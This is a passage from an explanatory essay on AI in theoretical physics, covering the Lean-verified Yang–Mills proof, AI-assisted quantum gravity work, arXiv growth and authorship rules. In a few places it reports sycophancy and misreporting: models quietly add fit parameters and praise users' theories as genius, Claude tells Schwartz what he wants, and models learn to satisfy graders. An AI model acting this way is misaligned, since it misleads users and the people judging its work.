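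On 10 November the committee published the Lean code and confirmed that it passed the machine check. According to 虎嗅网's second article, the members admitted that they needed AI to make sense of the code and did not fully understand the proof.

Lean (2026), a presentation on the language's website, describes an earlier case in which Johan Commelin and a team of mathematicians verified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, and even simplified it, without understanding all of it. We know that both Scholze's proof and the pure Yang–Mills proof are correct because Lean's kernel accepted every step. But physicists who want to apply the Yang–Mills proof's methods to another theory need to know why it works, and a successful check doesn't explain that. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI's proof of a different theorem was correct because it had a Lean version,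 but still needed time to digest it.

On 25 November the committee released the written proof and all the other material it had received from OpenAI. In the accompanying statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that checking the validity of the formal proof was easy because a computer does it. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

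A theorem can be too weak in this sense because the axioms alone don't single out Yang–Mills theory. A theory of particles that never interact satisfies them too. A formal statement also has to include a property that only Yang–Mills theory has, and choosing that property takes knowledge of physics.

The committee argues that this experience justifies a short, fixed delay before publication, so that readers get the material with an explanation of what it establishes. Its members found a weakness, although outside experts might have found it just as quickly if they had had the code. The committee now leaves the policy to the wider physics community and will release new material as it arrives. It has assessed only the first submission, on pure Yang–Mills theory, and has marked the rest as unassessed.

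### Is it the theorem that the prize asks for?

OpenAI presented its result as half of the Millennium Prize problem. According to 虎嗅网, critics called that an exaggeration, arguing that the problem's official description explicitly rules out proofs of "weak existence".

Mathematicians usually prove weak existence by showing that a list of approximations stays bounded. Some selection from the list must then converge to a limit, but this doesn't show what the limit is like. For example, the list 1, 0.1, 1, 0.01, 1, 0.001 and so on stays between 0 and 1, but one selection of its terms converges to 1 and another to 0. If 0 stands for a theory in which nothing interacts, proving only that some limit exists is of little use, because the limit could be 0.

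Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what else the proof establishes about the limit. If the proof also shows that the theory obeys the axioms and behaves correctly at short distances, then weak existence was only an intermediate step. The committee's stronger tests resolve much of the objection, because they were designed to establish that the theory is Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe helped write both the prize problem and the committee's statement, so the committee is unlikely to have misunderstood what the problem requires. But the committee took no position on the prize in its statement of 25 November.

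The problem leaves some room for disagreement about what counts as a solution. A PhysicsOverflow user who was trying to write all the Millennium problems in formal language found most of them routine but got stuck on this one, and concluded that it was less a conjecture than an under-specified request to develop a theory. Before OpenAI's announcement, von Hippel had expected AI to solve other Millennium problems first, because he thought that whoever solved this one would also have to persuade people that a particular approach counted as a solution.

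The million dollars has clearly not been won, because the problem asks for one proof that the theory exists and has a mass gap, and nobody has proved the mass gap. "Half" reasonably describes which parts are finished, but it may be misleading about how much of the difficulty remains.

### Why many physicists were unmoved

Most physicists found the proof technically impressive but didn't change their work because of it. According to 虎嗅网's retelling, Karch wrote on social media that the proof only tidied things up for people who are fussy about mathematics, and that no physicist cared.

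Jaffe and Frank Quinn explained this attitude well in a 1993 paper, quoted on nLab, where they claimed that rigorous proof does for mathematics what experiment does for the natural sciences. By that standard, particle accelerator experiments gave physicists the equivalent of a proof of Yang–Mills theory long ago, and the new theorem doesn't change any of the theory's numerical predictions.

Von Hippel thinks the shrug is partly out of date. Mathematicians used to take so long to make a theory exact that physicists had moved on by the time they finished, but he points out that "math is no longer slow". Companies can train a model on problems in Lean without human graders because Lean's kernel checks every attempt, so models could become good at proving things about a physical theory once somebody has expressed it in Lean. He regards the mass gap as the first test of this, and he doubts that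 AI will prove much else about such theories if it can't manage that. Other proofs might also be too expensive for companies to pursue without the publicity of a Millennium Prize.

If von Hippel is right, the definitions may matter more to physicists than the theorem. Karch's indifference is still reasonable for now, because anything physicists might gain from the proof depends on later results that nobody has yet.

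### What Lean cannot certify

Physicists can use Lean without first constructing an exact theory, as long as they state their assumptions explicitly. The Lean project *seiberg-witten*, on Reservoir, does this for a theory related to Yang–Mills. It lists the physical inputs as named postulates, H0 to H7, and Lean checks that a well-known solution follows from them. A physicist who doubts the solution then knows which assumptions to question.

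Lean can't check whether the postulates describe nature. It could certify that θ″ = −(g/L) θ gives a 1-metre pendulum a period of 2.006 seconds, whatever the starting angle. But a pendulum released from 60 degrees would take 2.153 seconds, because the equation uses θ in place of sin θ, which is accurate only at small angles. Similarly, pure Yang–Mills theory leaves out quarks, so it isn't a complete description of anything in nature.

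A stopwatch can test a prediction about a pendulum. Harlow's field has no such instrument, and according to 虎嗅网's retelling, he told Kagan-Kans that nobody can hand over a machine-checked certificate for the theory of quantum gravity. A theory can also pass every mathematical check and still fail an experiment. The simplest SU(5) theory, from 1974, predicts that protons occasionally decay. In the 1980s physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water for these decays and did not see them at the predicted rate, but a Lean proof that the theory makes this prediction would still be correct.

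## Choosing questions and testing theories of quantum gravity

AI agents can calculate and check only after somebody has decided what to calculate. Harlow thinks that in quantum gravity, 95 percent of the work comes before the calculation. For the Hawking–Page transition, for example, Claude calculated the coefficient only after Aharony and colleagues had worked out that its sign determines whether the transition is abrupt. An agent asked only whether the transition is abrupt would have had to work that out too.

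### When nobody supplies the problem

Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked to invent new problems focus "excessively on details that a human might find uninteresting". They also found that agents are bad at replacing a problem with a simpler one that is just as interesting. Planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, the setting of the nine-loop calculation, is a good example of such a simplification of the theory of the strong force. Most of the countless other ways to simplify that theory would not teach physicists anything.

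Physicists call this kind of judgement taste. Chandra and colleagues admit that they cannot quantify what they observed and that other researchers may have had different experiences. But Schwartz's experience with BootLoops was similar, since specialists had to steer Claude towards interesting questions.

The recent successes in mathematics provide little evidence about whether AI systems have the taste to choose good problems, because the systems didn't have to choose any. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) points out that people gave them both the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

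In *The Invariants of Physics Research*, Georgescu (2026) lists the search for questions, free play, deep craft and social interaction as four enduring parts of a physicist's work. Georgescu argues that all four are hard to automate because they depend on experience, community and time. This seems right about how people acquire taste in questions, since students learn what is interesting partly by seeing what their colleagues lose interest in. But an AI model might acquire taste differently, such as from records of which papers other physicists built on. Those records also reflect fashion, so the model might learn to choose popular questions instead of good ones.

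### Laughlin's guess

One discovery shows what such judgement can achieve. In 1982 experimenters at Bell Laboratories studied electrons in a thin layer, close to absolute zero and in a strong magnetic field, and measured how well the layer conducted at right angles to an applied voltage. Over a range of field strengths, this conductance stayed constant at one third of a natural unit. The existing theory, which treated the electrons as independent, explained only whole-number multiples of that unit.

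Physicists knew the equation for electrons that repel one another, but nobody could solve it for a hundred billion of them per square centimetre. In 1983 Robert Laughlin guessed a solution. It was a wavefunction, a formula that gives a number for every arrangement of the electrons, and the squared size of that number gives the arrangement's probability. If a complex number z marks each electron's position in the layer, in suitable units, Laughlin's formula is

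ψ = ∏ (zᵢ − zⱼ)³ × exp(−Σ |zₖ|²/4)

where the product runs over all pairs of electrons.

A few general requirements largely determine the wavefunction. In a strong field, it must be a polynomial in the positions times the exponential. Swapping two electrons must change its sign, so the power of each bracket must be odd. Electrons also repel one another, and a product over pairs makes it unlikely that any two are close. With a power of 3, halving the distance between two electrons makes the arrangement 64 times less likely, compared with 4 times for a power of 1.

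The power also determines how densely the electrons are packed. With 100 electrons, each position appears in 99 brackets, so its highest power is 3 × 99 = 297. Each power from 0 to 297 corresponds to one orbit, so the 100 electrons fill about a third of the 298 orbits, which matches the one third in the experiment.

A computer can solve the equation directly for a few electrons, and Laughlin's guess agreed with those solutions to better than 99 percent. The theory also predicted disturbances that carry a third of an electron's charge, which experimenters detected in 1997.

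The algebra is short, but it took judgement to decide that a simple, slightly wrong formula for all the electrons would explain more than an exact solution for six. Today's agents would probably find the simplest wavefunction that meets these requirements if asked, because GPT-5.2 Pro's conjecture about gluons was a similar guess. It is less clear that an agent would have thought to look for one. Giving today's models the 1982 data wouldn't test this, since they were all trained on text that contains the answer. A model trained only on text from before 1982 would be a fairer test.

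### Schwartz and Ginsberg in Denver

The best-known public argument about whether AI can ask good questions took place at the American Physical Society's summit in Denver in March 2026. According to *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026), Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He based this on the number of parameters, a model's adjustable numbers, which he said grows about tenfold a year. He also suggested that people may never understand a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess.

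Ginsberg replied that asking questions is "at least so far, 100% our domain". He argued that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus.

Neither of them had good evidence about how well AI can choose questions. The number of parameters measures a model's size, and a larger model may be better at calculating without being any better at choosing what to calculate. Ginsberg gave a plausible argument but no measurements, and part of it now looks wrong because GPT-6 Astra correctly contradicted the experts in Raju's test. That disagreement was about answers, though, so it doesn't refute Ginsberg's point about questions.

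Schwartz also said that AI could give the world 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one, by shifting the bell curve of physicists' talent upwards. If an Einstein is one person in a billion, about 6 standard deviations above the average, then raising everybody by only 1.7 standard deviations would make such people one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many. But this assumes that AI helps the most talented people as much as everyone else, and that talent is what limits discovery, which isn't the case in fields that are waiting for experimental data.

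The two speakers disagreed less about the future. Chua reports that both thought AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade. To test its progress, researchers could mix questions from agents with questions from physicists, hide where each came from, and ask specialists which ones they would spend a month on. A year later, the researchers could check which questions had produced results.

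### Does AI need answers that it can check?

Some physicists Aaronson knows estimate that AI's progress in physics is 6 to 12 months behind its progress in mathematics, according to 虎嗅网's retelling of the interviews. Aaronson argues that AI mastered mathematics and programming first because those subjects have their own ways of checking answers, which training depends on. 虎嗅网's second article makes the same argument by comparing these subjects to games with a referee. The deepest questions in physics have no referee, so AI should improve at them more slowly.

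Companies train models by having them attempt a problem many times. A program grades the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. If 2 of 16 attempts at a proof succeed, the proof checker Lean can pick out those two. Without a grader, training can't favour them over the other 14.

This explains rapid progress well, but models can sometimes improve without a perfect grader. They also learn from text, and skills carry over between subjects. Few physics calculations have been written in Lean, yet Astra does physics calculations as well as experts. Companies can also have people or other models grade work against a list of criteria, but a model may then learn to satisfy the grader, much as Claude sometimes gave Schwartz the answer he seemed to want.

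Mathematics supplies checkable answers on a huge scale. After OpenAI released its papers in October, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the papers had almost flattened his research area, 虎嗅网 reports. But mathematicians also choose definitions and decide which statements are worth proving, and Lean can't check whether those choices are good.

Whether answers in physics can be checked depends on the kind of physics. Calculations can be checked, and AI's progress on them is hardly behind its progress in mathematics. Theories of materials or fluids can be checked too, but an experiment may take months, while Lean can check many proofs in an hour. Sometimes the data already exist. When Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, he could immediately test it against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. An agent with a new theory of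 dark matter could similarly compare it with existing measurements of how galaxies rotate.

Quantum gravity has no such data. According to 虎嗅网, Harlow adds that it isn't even clear what the rules are. The argument is therefore convincing for his field but much less so for the rest of physics.

Amateur theories give some idea of what happens when nothing can prove a theory wrong. According to a German physicist's count cited by 虎嗅网, the number of papers about unified field theories on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can upload files, has grown more than 300-fold in two years. On a Reddit forum about doing physics with language models, users describe asking a model to test their ideas, only for it to add an adjustable parameter without telling them, fit the data suspiciously well, and praise the idea as a work of genius. Professional physicists would notice the extra parameter, but that check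 doesn't help with a theory that has no data to fit.

### Six months, twelve months or next summer

The 6-to-12-month estimate is second-hand and doesn't specify what physics is behind in. One way to test it is to count from September 2026, when OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. If the estimate is right, a comparable result in physics should appear between March and September 2027. The estimate also depends on physics following the same path as mathematics, which Kagan-Kans doubts.

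According to 虎嗅网, Schwartz is certain that by summer 2027 AI will do most of the creative steps itself and write whole papers without help. He expects that a year later people will no longer understand what it is doing. About seven months earlier, in March, he was much more cautious, allowing up to a decade for AI to learn to ask good questions.

Claude needed far less supervision for the nine-loop calculation than for Schwartz's collider paper, which may explain part of the change. But both calculations followed known methods. Writing a whole paper on an open question is harder, and no agent fully succeeded at it in Welleck's test. Repeating that test in summer 2027 would be a reasonable way to check whether Schwartz was right.

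Other forecasts are vaguer. 虎嗅网 mentions an OpenAI researcher who asked on X whether someone would solve quantum gravity within 12 months. It also mentions a prediction that the world's best theoretical physicist will be an AI within five years. Raju expects the current arrangement, in which AI calculates and people think, to last at least a few months, but says he doesn't know what will happen after that.

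Raju sees an opportunity in the meantime. Physicists have long told one another to "shut up and calculate", particularly about quantum mechanics, whose equations work very well although physicists disagree about what they mean. Chandra and colleagues suggest that physicists may now need to "stop and think". 虎嗅网 offers Einstein as a model because he was better known for thought experiments than for calculations. Harlow says in 虎嗅网 that the old way of doing physics is probably over, or soon will be, and that he isn't sad about it.

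### A collider 400 light-years in radius

Thought experiments can rule out theories that contradict themselves. To choose among the rest, physicists need measurements, and gravity is extremely weak between single particles. In simple estimates, its strength compared with the other forces grows with the square of the collision energy. It becomes comparable at about the Planck energy, which follows from the speed of light c, Newton's constant G and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) ħ:

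E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN was designed for collisions of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), a factor of about 9 × 10¹⁴ below the Planck energy. The expected size of quantum-gravity effects there is the inverse square of that factor, roughly one part in 10³⁰.

In a ring-shaped collider, magnets keep the particles on course. With magnets of a given strength, the radius has to grow in proportion to the energy. CERN's ring has a radius of 4.3 kilometres, so a ring for the Planck energy would need

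4.3 km × 9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ km

or about 400 light-years. A proton would take about 2,500 years to go round once. In practice it would never get that far, because protons radiate when magnets bend their paths. At CERN a proton loses about a billionth of its energy per lap, but the loss grows so steeply that a proton at the Planck energy would lose nearly everything long before it finished the first one.

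Physicists have therefore looked for indirect tests, which use distance or precision instead of energy. In some theories, high-energy light travels very slightly slower than other light. For a photon of 31 billion electronvolts, the difference might be a few parts in 10¹⁸, so after more than 7 billion years of travel it would arrive about a second late. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected such a photon less than a second after the start of a distant burst of gamma rays, which counts against the simplest of these theories. But many theories of quantum gravity predict no delay.

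Another proposal is to test whether gravity alone can entangle two tiny masses in a laboratory. A positive result would be strong evidence that gravity is a quantum force, but it wouldn't show which theory describes it. String theory, the best-known candidate, allows roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them. An AI that produced another consistent theory would add to the many that already exist. According to 虎嗅网's retelling, Karch thinks physicists have plenty of ideas and that the problem is experiment.

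### Gravity inside a causal diamond

Physicists have had a candidate to examine since 25 November 2026, when *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity for empty four-dimensional spacetime. The sole author, Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, thanks GPT-6 Astra for "detailed, back and forth collaboration" on several calculations and proofs. The collaboration lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens, nearly eleven times as many as Astra used for all 50 problems in Raju's test. At the average price per token in that test, they would cost about 1,200 dollars.

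OpenAI supplied the computing. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chandrasekaran also works on the company's reasoning team and thanks its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared the paper online, where some people took it to mean that AI had found a theory of everything. Chandrasekaran claims only a theory of gravity, which doesn't cover the other forces.

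Chandrasekaran's theory is meant to avoid the infinite answers that the usual approach, a series of loop corrections, gives for gravity. Chandrasekaran argues that the infinities come from writing the answer as a series. A simple integral shows how this can happen. The integral of e^(−gx) over all positive x is 1/g, which is finite for any positive g. But if e^(−gx) is expanded as 1 − gx + g²x²/2 − … and each term is integrated separately, every term is infinite. In the theory, gravity's own effect on spacetime suppresses the troublesome contributions, much as the exponential suppresses large x.

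The construction uses a causal diamond, the region of all events that a signal can pass through on its way from a chosen starting event to a chosen final event. Light rays spreading out from the start form one half of its boundary, and light rays converging on the end form the other. The two halves meet in a closed surface called the corner. Chandrasekaran solves Einstein's conditions on the two halves classically, then turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones.

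One of them serves as a clock. It measures how far a light ray gets between a point near the start and the corner, using a parameter u along the ray. In simplified form,

u = r ∫ e^(Ξ(v)) dv

where r is the corner's radius and v runs from a small number ε up to 1. Gravitational waves bend the light rays towards one another, and Ξ measures this focusing, which is never negative. The exponential is therefore at least 1, and the reading is at least r(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, a diamond whose reading is at most 0.9 metres must have a corner with a radius of at most 1 metre. So an upper limit on the clock also limits the corner's area.

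Chandrasekaran then argues that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states. Physicists have suspected this since the 1970s, when Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole's entropy is proportional to its area. In ordinary quantum field theory, any region has infinitely many independent states. Deriving a finite number from general relativity alone would be a major result, and much of the rest of the argument, including the part about the black hole's entropy, depends on it.

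### The critics' points

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, replied a day later. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026), he calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but argues that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He suggests three tests for any such theory:

- It should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting microstates, the different quantum states that look the same from outside. Oppenheim writes that Chandrasekaran instead uses an older mathematical argument, which rests on the finite number of states, and that the proof of finiteness assumes its own conclusion.
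- It should have the symmetry of general relativity, in which the physics does not depend on how anyone labels the points of spacetime. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all the axioms.
- It should turn into general relativity when quantum effects are small. Oppenheim objects that the argument for this uses a Hamiltonian, the quantity that determines how the system changes with time, which Chandrasekaran never constructs as a quantum operator.

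Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each of them. Of 21 obstacles, they judged that the paper solves 1, sidesteps 7, avoids 6 by assumption and does not mention the other 7. Oppenheim knows the subject well enough to stand by the overall verdict, but he didn't check every detail of the agents' work. He is not a neutral judge, because he has a rival theory in which gravity is not a quantum force.

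In the paper's closing discussion, Chandrasekaran acknowledges that he does not know whether the symmetry is enough to determine the theory's predictions, or whether imposing Einstein's conditions after introducing quantum mechanics would give the same results. He also leaves calculating the probability of two gravitons scattering off each other for later, although he calls it "an important test of our quantization".

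The most detailed criticism, *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026), came on 29 November. Mogni finds two gaps in the claim about the number of states.

It is unclear whether any states keep the clock's reading within its limit. The focusing Ξ depends on the square of a fluctuating quantity, and quantum uncertainty sets a minimum for these fluctuations on each short stretch of a light ray. Halving the length of each stretch doubles the minimum on each and doubles their number, so the lower bound on the total quadruples. As the stretches shrink towards zero, the clock's lowest possible reading exceeds any limit. Chandrasekaran's estimate avoids this problem by using stretches of a fixed length.

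Mogni proves this only for a simplified version of the theory, in which the gravitational waves are weak and the corner's shape is fixed, so the result might not hold in the full theory. Subtracting the minimum fluctuations is a common remedy in quantum field theory, but the focusing could then be negative, and the limit on the area would no longer follow.

The other gap is in the step from a limited area to a finite number of states. Chandrasekaran cuts the diamond in two, glues it back together and adds up the contributions from every possible state at the cut. In Mogni's analysis, one such sum gives every state a weight above some fixed minimum. If the minimum were 0.01, a thousand states would contribute at least 10, and infinitely many would make the sum infinite. The sum is therefore finite only if the number of states is finite, which is what Chandrasekaran wants to prove. Oppenheim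 makes essentially the same complaint about the proof of finiteness.

Neither critic has shown that the theory is wrong. Mogni concludes that two steps are "not established", and Chandrasekaran or somebody else may still fill the gaps. For now, the paper is better described as a programme for a theory than as a finished theory.

Oppenheim says that physics has nothing like Lean and expects more false alarms. But the number of states in a causal diamond is a mathematical question, and Mogni could find the gaps within days without any experiment. Oppenheim's three tests are also mostly mathematical. They could give AI models a target and rule out many candidate theories. Several theories may still pass all three, and then only an experiment could decide between them.

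### Would they make the trade?

Kagan-Kans asked several of the experts whether they would accept the end of human physics in exchange for the solution to quantum gravity. 虎嗅网's retelling includes their answers.

Schwartz joked that this would be selling one's soul to the devil for the answer, but said he would do it and people would just have to be humbler. Maldacena thinks it doesn't matter who creates the knowledge as long as people can still understand it. If Schwartz is right that by 2028 nobody will be able to follow AI's work, the answer might not meet that condition. Raju, speaking more generally about what AI might discover, said that if somebody told physicists what dark matter is, they could hardly complain that they hadn't wanted to know so soon.

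Others care a great deal about who does the work. Chang reports that Janna Levin told the New York Times she feels an urgent need to finish her current research so that people will know it was done before AI arrived. Harlow would refuse the trade. He said he probably wouldn't look at the result, and would find a bar where he could play the piano.

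## Publishing, reading and crediting papers made with AI

Physicists usually put a new paper on the preprint server arXiv before a journal reviews it. The server's hep-th section covers theoretical high-energy physics, including most work on quantum gravity. According to 虎嗅网's retelling of the interviews, hep-th received about 30 percent more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, the largest annual rise was 8 percent.

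### Counting the papers

Submission counts are easy to get wrong. In February 2026 Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), a post on the blog Not Even Wrong, that submissions had nearly doubled, but he had searched by the date of each paper's latest revision. A paper posted in March 2025 and revised in January 2026 therefore counted as a January 2026 paper. Searching this way makes the most recent months look busiest, whenever the search is run. *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* (Chang, 2026) describes how Claude Code repeated the searches using original submission dates. Woit's corrected figures show 928 papers from 1 January to mid-February, a 13 percent rise from 820 a year earlier. The rise is about two and a half times the change that chance alone would typically produce.

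Submissions grew faster later in the year. In *HEP-TH and AI*, on Not Even Wrong, Woit found that submissions over three months were about a third higher than in earlier years, and that August's were 49 percent higher than the previous year's. Von Hippel commented there that someone else's month-by-month analysis showed a sharp rise starting between April and May. These figures fit the 30 percent well. If growth stayed at 13 percent until the end of April, it averaged about 41 percent from May to October.

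arXiv's listing *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025) has 773 entries, including papers filed mainly under other sections. With 30 percent growth, the same listing for October 2026 would have about 1,000.

It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI. Even if hep-th had grown by 8 percent without AI, matching its previous maximum, 22 of the 30 percentage points would remain unexplained. Slow changes, such as the growing number of physicists in China, can't explain a jump within a few months. A change in arXiv's moderation could cause a sudden jump, and one commenter on Woit's blog noted that the rules have changed a lot, but arXiv has been rejecting more papers, which would lower the count.

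Woit saw relatively few papers that advertised their dependence on AI, but AI can speed up a paper without writing any of it, so counting such papers doesn't show how much physicists use it. The physicist Chethan Krishnan commented that AI saves him time on first drafts and makes it much easier to enter an unfamiliar subfield, so he now pursues ideas he would once have dropped. Readers can also overestimate AI's role in a paper. Woit presented one string theory paper as an example of what AI agents can produce, and one of its authors replied that no agent had written it. The AI in the paper was a machine-learning technique for speeding up statistics.

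Evidence from other fields is mixed. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that growth in submissions across one platform's journals rose from 17 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in 2026, and that the smallest and least selective journals grew fastest. Economists have the same tools, yet the blog paulgp reports no explosion of economics papers on arXiv. One plausible reason is that long calculations slowed theoretical physicists more than they slowed economists. AI probably accounts for most of the rise in hep-th, but nobody has measured its share directly.

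### More papers than anyone can read

虎嗅网 reports that Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but their science is probably quite solid. Woit looked quickly through the August papers and thought they were, if anything, less interesting than before. Both could be right, because a correct calculation can answer an uninteresting question.

Kevin Zhou, who follows the neighbouring section for particle phenomenology, noticed that papers were becoming less interesting before he noticed that there were more of them, because his journal club was having trouble finding papers worth discussing. He also kept a folder of what he took to be poor AI-generated papers in his own small specialty. They arrived about once a month at the start of 2025 and once a week by the end. The early ones were easy to spot, and one plotted e^(−x) to show readers what it looks like. Later ones explained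 coherently why their idea mattered, but lacked a logical argument in the middle, where they should have justified it.

So a reader can no longer judge a paper by its introduction. Automatic detectors aren't much help either. When Woit ran a paragraph of one hep-th paper through a detector, the result was an 84 percent probability that AI had written the paragraph. The physicist Alessandro Strumia replied that many authors use AI only to improve their grammar, which can also trigger a detector.

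Aaronson compares the flood of papers to an endless buffet, where a person can digest only so much even if every dish is superb. The October 2025 listing averaged about 35 papers per working day. Skimming each for five minutes would already have taken almost three hours a day, and 30 percent more papers would take nearly four. Physicists have therefore long relied on colleagues, journals and familiar names to choose what to read. Zhou reports that some senior physicists no longer read arXiv at all, and he expects discussion to retreat to private channels and the coffee machine.

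### Keeping ideas secret

Discussing ideas has also become riskier. According to 虎嗅网, Karch says that a colleague who hears an idea can immediately set an agent to work on it, so anyone who thinks they have a big idea has to be much more discreet. Levin was reluctant to describe her current work to the New York Times for the same reason.

Slow calculations used to protect physicists who discussed unfinished work. If someone mentions an idea at a conference six months into a year-long calculation by hand, a listener who starts from nothing is half a year behind. If an AI agent can do the calculation in ten hours, as Claude did for the core of Kahya's thesis, the listener could have the result the next morning.

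The danger is greatest in fields like Harlow's, where he says deciding what to calculate is nearly all the work, so describing an idea gives most of that work away. It is smaller where an expert still has to supervise the calculation. Someone who overheard Schwartz's plan for the C-parameter could have given it to Claude, but would probably have published the wrong factorization theorem.

Physicists can protect an idea by posting it early, since a preprint carries a date. But this adds short, half-finished papers to a literature that is already too long to read. Nobody has measured how common the new secrecy is, and most of the direct evidence for it comes from statements by Karch and Levin.

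### Rules for disclosure and authorship

In May 2026 Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year over invented references or other obvious AI output. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real data. A detection program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the year, arXiv may require some authors to get work, typically three papers, through peer review before it lifts all restrictions.

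All co-authors normally share responsibility for a paper if they agreed to be listed. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted it.

These rules penalize carelessness, not the use of AI. An invented reference is good evidence that no author read the paper properly, and it takes a minute to check. A paper with real references and a wrong argument passes. The route back also depends on journals being stricter than arXiv, which is no longer certain. An anonymous commenter on Woit's blog explained that arXiv reconsiders a rejected paper once a reputable journal has published it, so people with poor papers have a reason to try journals first. The paper that Woit put through the detector had already appeared in *Nuclear Physics B*.

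Most large journal publishers do not accept AI as an author, because an author has to answer for the work. In 2023 Elsevier, which publishes *Nuclear Physics B* and *Physics Letters B*, introduced rules that also require authors to declare their use of AI in preparing a manuscript. Physicists give credit in different ways within such limits. Maldacena and Witten name the models in their acknowledgements. The gluon paper instead has a co-author from OpenAI, Kevin Weil, the vice president in charge of the company's science initiative (Harvard Gazette, 2026).

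Sarah Demers is leading the American Physical Society's work on a statement about AI, which Quanta Magazine says should appear around spring 2027. She finds the most agreement that physicists are responsible for whatever they publish under their names and need some way to validate a model's output. Physicists disagree about whether they must also understand how the model works. Declaring which model was used would not address Demers's objection that models don't credit their sources.

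### The GPT-5 idea in *Physics Letters B*

In December 2025 Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University announced that *Physics Letters B* had accepted a paper whose main idea came from GPT-5. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) is about nonlinear quantum mechanics, a possible change to the standard theory that would make the rule for how a system evolves over time depend on the system's state.

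Relativity restricts such changes. If no light signal can connect two events, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which came first, so both orders must lead to the same physics. In the Tomonaga-Schwinger method, which dates from the 1940s, physicists move a quantum state forward one small patch of space at a time. They can update patch x before patch y, repeat the calculation in the other order, and compare the results. GPT-5 suggested applying this test to nonlinear theories, and Hsu concluded that they generally fail it.

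The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* describes Hsu's method, in which one model proposes an idea and a second checks it. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, adds that the models go back and forth for a few rounds and that agreement between them is taken as a good sign. Hsu's paper also went through peer review. A referee prompted him to test one more theory, according to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of his podcast, Manifold.

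Within days, Jonathan Oppenheim, who later criticised Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity, found a basic problem. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025), he shows that the test detects something else. A term in a theory is local if it describes each point using only quantities at that point. Applied to four kinds of term, the test gives these results:

| Kind of term | Depends on the state? | Result |
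|---|---|---|
| Local | No | Passes |
| Nonlocal | No | Fails |
| Local | Yes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Yes | Fails |

The result depends only on whether the term is local. But Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown around 1990 that local nonlinear theories also conflict with relativity. In their argument, Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles whose spins always turn out opposite, and a nonlinear term acts on Bob's particle in proportion to its average spin. Before anybody measures, that average is zero and the term has no effect. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's average becomes −1 and the term switches on at once, however far away he is. The test misses this conflict because it doesn't include a measurement on an entangled pair.

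Hsu had noticed that the local nonlinear theory passes the test, but argued that it fails anyway because the evolution destroys a property the test assumes, that operations at distant points don't affect each other. Diósi (2026) identifies a mistake in this argument in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*. The state no longer evolves by one fixed transformation, but for any given state the fields still do, and that is enough to preserve the property. Diósi therefore concludes that the equation is consistent with relativity, although measuring entangled particles would still allow signals faster than light. Oppenheim describes such a theory as violating relativity, but the difference is in wording, and both critics reject Hsu's argument. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) treated Hsu's argument as rebutted.

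In the comments under Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), Hsu replied that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, including one by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran that is meant to escape the older objections. That theory fails the new test, so the test might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. This is a fair defence of the question, but the example doesn't support the test, because Kaplan and Rajendran's theory is nonlocal in Oppenheim's sense and would fail on either account of what the test measures.

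Referees missed the error, and when Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, none of them found it until he pointed them towards it. They may have checked whether each equation followed from the last, as the second model presumably did for Hsu, but not whether the test was the right one for the question. A referee could have found the error by trying the test on a term that is nonlocal but does not depend on the state. Such a term fails the test even though it is linear.

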